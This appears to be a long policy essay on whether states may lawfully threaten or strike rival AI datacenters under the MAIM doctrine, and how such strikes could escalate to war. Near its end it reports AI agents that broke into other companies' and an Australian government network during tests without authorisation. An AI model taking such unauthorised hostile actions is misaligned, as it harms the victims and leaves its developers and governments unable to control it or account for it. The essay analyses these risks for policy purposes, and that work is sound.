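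Threatening a strike may be unlawful, as well as carrying one out. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is an illegal threat. This is a problem for MAIM, under which states should make their willingness to sabotage common knowledge. A government could break Article 2(4) just by announcing that it would bomb any intelligence recursion, though preparing to do so in secret would not be a threat.

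The shift in attitudes that Hendrycks and Khoja expect could eventually change the law, if enough states acted on it and other states accepted their actions. But the country in the lead would have strong reason to object, and any new right to attack AI projects would belong to its rivals too. Their argument is weak as a description of the law in 2026 but stronger as a moral argument, because a rule that makes a country wait until it can no longer resist is hard to defend.

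A treaty would help B's legal case more. If A had promised not to start a recursion, starting one would be a wrongful act, and B could respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to bring A back into compliance. These could include some cyber disruption but not force. A treaty by itself also wouldn't allow the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed against countries outside his moratorium, because treaties bind only the states that join them.

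### When a cyberattack counts as force

The *Tallinn Manual* treats a cyber operation as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Its authors regarded Stuxnet as a use of force because it broke centrifuges, but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack, which is a graver category and the one that triggers Article 51. Applied to the steps of the escalation ladder, their approach gives roughly these results:

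| Measure | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No | No |
| Tampering that spoils a training run | Probably not | No |
| Cyberattack that shuts a datacenter for days | Disputed | Probably not |
| Cyberattack that wrecks its equipment | Yes, on most views | Disputed |
| Missile strike | Yes | Almost certainly |

Governments disagree about which cyberattacks count as a use of force and which justify self-defence. France has said that a cyber operation with no physical effects might still be a use of force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force gives the victim a right of self-defence, so it could claim that right after a cyberattack that other governments considered too minor to justify it.

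Sabotage may be unlawful even if it doesn't amount to a use of force. International law has no general ban on spying, but it forbids states from coercing one another on matters each is entitled to decide for itself, which arguably include AI research. Tampering with a project to make a government abandon it looks much more like coercion than copying the project's files does.

### What makes a datacenter a military target

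A first strike in peacetime would itself start an armed conflict, so the rules on targeting would apply to it. Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, which no one may attack. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

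For a datacenter, the important words are "use", meaning what armed forces do with it now, and "purpose", meaning what they will do with it later. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák, whose comments to Politico appear in Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, says a datacenter could qualify by storing military intelligence or powering AI tools for the military. Just Security adds that a company's contract with the armed forces is not enough, because the particular building has to serve them or be almost certain to do so. Having once trained a model that soldiers now use is also not enough if that model runs elsewhere.

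Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, interpret "purpose" more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract can be enough to show intended military use. Exceptionally powerful computers might also qualify before any armed force uses them, because a military could turn to them for extra computing power. On this reading, almost any frontier AI datacenter could become a target in a war, though Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming so.

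Alcala and Nasu are stricter about military advantage. If other servers hold the same information or can do the same work, they think destroying one may not offer enough advantage to make it a lawful target. On Just Security's view, destroying it still offers a definite advantage, though a smaller one. An AI project with copies of its weights and spare chips at other sites might be safer in law as well as in practice, at least on Alcala and Nasu's view.

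The United States also claims a right to attack objects that economically sustain an enemy's war effort, a position most other states reject. The dispute usually concerns oil, as in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate*. An AI company that provided a large share of a country's tax revenue might also be a lawful target under the American theory, and American companies are the most likely to grow that large.

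### Legal views of the Amazon attacks

Iran justified its March 2026 attacks on Amazon datacenters by saying that the US military used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Lawfare. If so, they may have been lawful targets. Just Security found no public evidence that any armed force used the datacenters. It also notes that the United States requires cloud companies to keep US government data inside the country or on US bases, unless an official authorises an exception.

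An attacker that is unsure whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian media said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker must establish that role before it strikes. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but does not reach a final verdict because the facts are not public.

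Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) that the infrastructure Iran attacked was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. It finds too little information to say the same of the American and Israeli strikes on datacenters in Tehran, but says such strikes risk being indiscriminate. Given the presumption of civilian status, Iran's public case is weak, though any evidence it has not made public could change that.

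Russia and Ukraine have since had a similar argument. Russia hit a datacenter in Kyiv, in an attack that killed four people, and claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence used the site. Ukraine's foreign minister called such sites civilian infrastructure that carries life-saving missile warnings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Ukraine struck Russian datacenters in return, and Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thought these attacks probably broke humanitarian law too.

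Article 52(1) forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and Just Security treats this rule as customary law. If two AI powers threatened each other's commercial datacenters, an unlawful strike by one would not make the other's retaliation lawful.

### A datacenter that also serves hospitals

Suppose that A's largest datacenter trains a frontier model and also runs software for banks and hospitals. If A's armed forces use the datacenter to choose targets or analyse intelligence, it is probably a military objective. If they do not, B has to argue from the datacenter's purpose and show that A will put the finished model to military use. This takes more than the suspicion that MAIM relies on. The advantage B gains must also be military. Keeping A's economy from racing ahead would not count, and neither would saving the world from an uncontrolled AI, though that is probably the reason most outsiders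 would sympathise with.

According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who spoke to The Intercept (2026), the dominant view is that the whole building becomes a lawful target if B can meet these conditions. The proportionality rule still forbids an attack if B expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage it anticipates.

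Lawyers disagree about what to include in this comparison. Just Security reports that the United States and Israel would leave out the hospital's servers because they are part of the target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would count them as civilian damage. Under both views, B must count staff in the building and patients elsewhere whose deaths it could foresee if hospital systems failed. Inconvenience to bank customers who cannot see their balances counts only if it leads to physical harm, such as hunger.

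Lost records are harder to classify, because lawyers dispute whether data is an "object". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses this in relation to a Ukrainian cyber operation that destroyed Russian tax databases. If data is not an object, erasing a bank's only records might not count as damage in B's calculation. Erasing A's model weights might also not count as an attack, in which case B would face fewer legal limits on doing it.

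No formula converts months of delay into an acceptable number of deaths. B's leaders could weigh those deaths only against the military advantage they expected from this strike, even if they thought that preventing superintelligence would justify almost any loss. That advantage might be modest if A could resume the work elsewhere within a few months.

B must also take feasible precautions. It could strike at night, when fewer people are at work, or use a cyberattack if that would achieve the same result with less harm. It must warn civilians of an attack that may affect them unless circumstances do not permit a warning. A warning would let the staff leave, but it would also let them copy the weights to another site, so B would probably claim the exception.

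A also has a duty to keep military computing away from civilian services where it can, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks that mixing them could itself raise legal concerns. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) links the danger civilians face to governments' peacetime decisions about where to put datacenters and how to protect them. MAIM's advice to build in remote places would help, but it would help more if the hospital's software ran somewhere else.

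Attacking the power plant might spare the people in the datacenter but harm many more outside it. A plant that supplies an army base or a datacenter in military use may be a military objective. The Public International Law and Policy Group (2025), in an article defending Ukraine's conduct, argues that power grids and heating plants built for civilians are not, but that is too broad as a general rule. Even if a plant qualifies, proportionality can forbid the attack. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. Its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that even where a site might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

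An attack on a gas plant that feeds only the datacenter would be easier to justify, because few other people would lose power. An attack on a nuclear plant would be much harder to justify, because Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a nuclear power station if doing so could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The article makes an exception only if the plant's electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and there is no other feasible way to end that support.

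## Could a strike on a datacenter lead to war?

A missile strike on a datacenter would almost certainly count as an armed attack, so the victim could claim a right to use force in self-defence. Every known missile or drone attack on a datacenter has come during a war already under way, so nobody has seen how a nuclear power would respond if such a strike started the fighting.

### From one building to a wider war

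If country B bombs country A's datacenter, A's most obvious response is to bomb one of B's. This looks proportionate, and both governments could stop there. Russia and Ukraine have already traded strikes on datacenters. Both sides' datacenters were also attacked in the 2026 war with Iran, as Georgia Tech notes, though not necessarily in retaliation.

An even exchange is difficult when two countries spread their chips across sites differently. Suppose country B destroys half of country A's computing power by striking one site. If B has divided its own chips equally among eight sites, A must hit four of them to destroy the same share. A would consider this equal, but B would see four strikes in return for one.

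A might also attack the ships, aircraft or launchers that B used, to prevent another strike. Some of these may also carry nuclear weapons. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, takes either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American forces destroyed DF-26 launchers to stop conventional attacks, they could also destroy part of China's nuclear arsenal, and Chinese commanders would have to consider whether the United States was trying to disarm them.

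Allies could become involved because they host datacenters or the forces that attack them. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that new datacenter hubs will become high-value targets and may change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. An attacker might prefer to strike an American company's site in Japan or Australia rather than one in Texas, to avoid hitting American soil. But it would then be attacking a second country, which the United States is bound by treaty to help defend. If American bombers flew from Japanese bases to attack China, those bases would become targets as well.

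Either government might then threaten to use nuclear weapons. Carrying out the threat could be suicidal, but the threat might still work by raising the risk that events would get out of control. Kluth notes that Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Each side might send submarines to sea and put bombers on alert to show that it was serious, but this would also give the other side more actions to misread.

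Suppose that a strike has an 80% chance of provoking retaliation, that retaliation has a 40% chance of leading to attacks on military forces, and that those have a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use. The chance of nuclear use is then

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03

A desperate leader might accept a 3% risk. But a strike would probably only delay the rival's project, so the attacker might have to repeat it. After five strikes at the same odds, the risk is about 15%:

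1 − 0.968^5 ≈ 0.15

These probabilities are invented, and the risk of war would probably rise with each strike. But they show why a leader should not judge the danger of a policy of repeated strikes by the danger of a single strike.

### Why a closing window rewards early action

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether the same reasoning could lead two countries to war when each had only a slight temptation to attack first.

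Fear of being attacked can be enough to make a country attack first. Suppose that it loses 100 if its rival attacks first but only 40 if it attacks first itself, because it then faces weaker retaliation. If *p* is the chance that the rival will attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*, so attacking first is better once *p* exceeds 40%.

Now suppose that B is waiting while A approaches superintelligence. Even if A never attacks, B thinks there is a 20% chance that A will come to dominate it, which would also cost B 100. B's expected cost of waiting is now

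100*p* + 20(1 − *p*)

This exceeds 40 once *p* is above 25%. B is more willing to attack even though it has no new evidence that A plans to attack. B may also be running out of time to strike for other reasons, for example because A is building bunkers or spreading its chips across more sites.

A's leaders can work this out too. They might hurry to finish the project before B is ready to strike, or attack B's launchers while they still can. B would see either step as a reason to act sooner.

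These fears can build on each other quickly. Suppose each government thinks the other's leader is equally likely to be any of ten kinds. One kind always attacks. The other nine attack only if they put the chance of being attacked above 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 85%. The kind that always attacks makes that chance at least 10%, so the kind with the 5% threshold would attack too. That raises the chance to 20%, so the next kind would attack, and this continues until all ten would. If the nine thresholds were ten points higher, the process would never start and the chance would stay at 10%. Real leaders do not reason this mechanically, but the example shows how modest reassurance could prevent a war.

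Schelling's remedy for surprise attack was to protect each side's weapons, so that neither could gain much by striking first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would do the opposite with datacenters by having states leave them exposed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a country that loses a datacenter can still retaliate with all its missiles. Striking first would give the attacker more time in the AI race, but it would not protect the attacker from its rival's nuclear forces. The attacker's leaders should therefore be more cautious than Schelling's householder, who might shoot an armed burglar for fear of being shot first. They might not be if they believe the rival's AI will soon leave them with no usable nuclear forces of their own.

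### A state with little AI of its own

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia's position as a great power depends heavily on its nuclear weapons, which a superintelligence might neutralise. Russia cannot expect to win the race, and a Chinese victory might be as dangerous for it as an American one.

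Russia also has less AI to lose, especially since Ukraine's attacks on Yandex. Suppose China and Russia would each lose 100 units of value if a foreign superintelligence dominated them, and a strike would reduce the chance of that from 60% to 40%. The strike is then worth 20 units to either country. If China would lose 30 units and Russia 2 from retaliation against their datacenters, only Russia gains by attacking. To deter Russia, the United States would have to threaten something else Russia values, such as its military bases, which would bring the two countries closer to a general war.

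Attacking datacenters would not be a good option for Russia, even though it has a strong motive. Because a delay would not let Russia catch up, it would have to keep attacking American projects, and then do the same to China, its most important economic partner. Russia seems more likely to threaten strikes to win a place in an American-Chinese agreement, or access to the technology. Even threats would complicate a crisis, because if an American datacenter then burned down for no clear reason, the United States would have to consider whether Russia or China was responsible, and both have nuclear weapons.

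### Which dangers does a declared policy add?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the RAND critics of MAIM, worry that governments with poor intelligence on their rivals will attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race itself. They argue that rational states will escalate with or without MAIM if they do nothing to cooperate, and they expect a secretive race between heavily protected projects to be worse.

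They are largely right about motives. Kennedy's administration studied attacks on China's nuclear programme without first announcing a doctrine of preventive strikes, and an American president who feared a Chinese superintelligence would surely ask for similar plans. But announcing a policy of sabotage would change several of the dangers:

| Danger | Without a declared policy | Effect of declaring one |
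|---|---|---|
| A state fears that its rival will dominate it | Already present | Little direct effect, though inspections might reduce the fear |
| Leaders act on a false alarm | Already present | Worse if forces are ready to attack, better if the accused can explain itself |
| A limited strike looks like the start of a general war | Already present | Smaller if both sides know the escalation ladder |
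| An accident looks like sabotage | Already present | Greater, because each side has said it is willing to sabotage |
| Leaders attack to protect their credibility | Small | Greater |
| Datacenters remain easy to destroy | Lasts until their owners protect them | Lasts longer if states agree not to protect them |

If country B has publicly threatened to sabotage country A's AI projects, A could become much more likely to blame B for an accident. Suppose A's training run fails, and investigators find evidence that is twice as likely if B sabotaged the run as if it did not. If they initially put the chance that B was responsible at 10%, they should raise it to about 18%. If B's threats had led them to start at 30%, the same evidence should raise it to about 46%. A cautious government might investigate further at 18% but prepare to retaliate at 46%.

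Red lines also put pressure on the governments that declare them. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. When he did not order strikes after a chemical attack the next year, critics accused him of damaging American credibility. A president who had promised to stop any intelligence recursion might order a strike on doubtful evidence, partly to avoid the same accusation.

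Hendrycks and Khoja's reply covers the fear of domination and the poor intelligence, which any race would involve. It works less well for readiness to attack, suspicion after accidents and the pressure to keep a promise. They could answer that MAIM also includes communication and inspections, which might reduce the total risk. But inspections take years to negotiate, while a government can announce a threat in an afternoon. If the two countries adopted only the threat, they would get most of the added danger and little of the benefit.

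### Reactions to the CNAS study

The Chinese press reacted angrily to Stokes's study in September 2026. Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and said that China "will not let this fantasy succeed". It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if governments could treat any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids as strategic threats. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) called the idea extremely reckless in its headline and described it as a push from technological competition towards a hot war.

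William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, warned that strikes would "risk starting a shooting war", according to a news report excerpted on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*. In the same report, Stokes said that American agencies would have to consider the danger of a general war when working out which facilities to attack and with which weapons.

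None of these people speaks for a government. Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly adopted or ruled out strikes on datacenters as a way to stop a rival's AI. Both have reasons to stay silent, since ruling out strikes would give up some leverage and announcing a policy of strikes might be an unlawful threat.

### Intrusions that no government ordered

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AIs had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during tests (Biddle, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026). An OpenAI model also hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this raised, for the first time, the possibility of AI committing hostile acts without any political decision.

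Australia is an American ally and could ask Washington what had happened. Suppose instead that the model had entered the network of a Chinese AI company and damaged a training run. Chinese investigators would find a skilled intrusion by an American AI running on American servers, which is roughly what they would expect from American sabotage. The United States would deny ordering it whether or not it had.

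The developer might not know in time either whether its own AI carried out an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials could honestly have denied any American involvement for a week and then had to retract the denial.

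A government could also use AI agents to attack a rival's project and blame a faulty test. The more often real accidents happen, the more believable this excuse becomes, and the harder it is for an innocent government to prove that it did not intend an attack.

The near-clash in Biddle's title had a different cause. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

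Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the mistake.

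CNN relied on four unnamed sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Biddle, whose account of the incident relies on CNN's, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction.

If the sources are right, a chatbot's mistake got as far as a military operation before anyone caught it, but boarding the ship would not necessarily have started a war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and China protested but did not fight. The chatbot also did not act by itself in 2026, since a person asked it a question and passed on the answer.

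A similar mistake about a datacenter would be harder to catch. A boarding party can inspect a ship's cargo for weapons parts, but an analyst judging whether a datacenter is running an intelligence recursion would have more ambiguous evidence. Leaders who believed they were about to lose their chance to strike might also skip the final check.

### Remote sites and advance warnings

If large AI datacenters were far from cities, as MAIM's proponents advise, a strike would kill fewer people and the attacked country's leaders would face less public pressure to retaliate. Remote sites suit AI training quite well because no customers are waiting for quick answers.

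But fewer expected deaths also make it easier to order a strike. In the earlier example with the closing window, suppose remote siting reduces the loss from attacking first from 40 to 30. B would then attack if it saw at least a 12.5% chance of being attacked, instead of 25%. Remote siting makes a strike less likely to turn into a war but may make the strike itself more likely, so it could raise or lower the overall risk of war.

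Governments also tend to put nuclear weapons in remote places. The United States keeps some of its long-range missiles in silos on the plains around Cheyenne, Wyoming, which also has large datacenters. China has built missile silos in the deserts of Gansu, a province it has also chosen for one of its national computing hubs. A missile on its way to a datacenter in either place could look like an attack on nuclear forces, so a safe site would need to be far from silos as well as cities.

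Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to signal in advance which situations would lead them to threaten more severe sabotage. This gives the other side time to change course and makes a later strike less of a surprise.

An attacker could also warn the other side just before a strike. In June 2025, Iran gave notice before it fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Nobody was hurt, and President Trump announced a ceasefire within hours. Iran could give notice because it mainly wanted to be seen to respond, while a government attacking a datacenter would need to destroy it.

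Even so, an hour's notice might cost that government less than it seems. Staff could leave, but nobody could move tens of thousands of chips. Engineers could save the latest model weights, since a file of two terabytes takes less than three minutes to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second:

16,000 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

An attacker would lose little by giving a warning before a strike, because a careful developer would already have a recent copy of its model elsewhere. The main drawback is that a warning would also alert the air defences. Warnings would therefore be most practical at undefended sites, and leaders in the race with good air defences would be the least likely to be warned.

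### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but used the term "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the channel is not limited to superintelligence as this debate defines it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

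The channel was still being set up in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that it would let either country promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

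Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved when AI makes military decisions, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. By late November neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

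People made every decision in the mistake about the Chinese ship, so the promise of human involvement would not have prevented it. The incident channel could be more useful. If an American AI broke into a Chinese datacenter, Washington could use the channel to report the intrusion before Beijing found it, which would be much more convincing than a denial afterwards. Washington could also shut the AI down and share its records.

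That works only if Washington knows about the incident first, and it might not, since OpenAI went a week without knowing about the Hugging Face incident. Bessent's description also covers incidents involving a country's own models. A victim of an unexplained failure needs to be able to ask questions as well as receive warnings. Asking would probably require it to disclose some of its own project's secrets, so it might keep quiet and suspect the worst.

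China might also refuse to answer a call during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. A channel that technicians use for routine incidents might be more likely to stay open during such a dispute than one reserved for ministers in a crisis, because the technicians would know one another and need less political permission.

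Russia is not part of the arrangement, although Putin joined Trump and Xi for talks in Shenzhen. He said afterwards that the three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch for security threats from AI, according to iDNES.cz. If Russian hackers or a Russian missile damaged an American AI project, China could use the channel to deny responsibility, but the United States would still have to decide whether to believe it.
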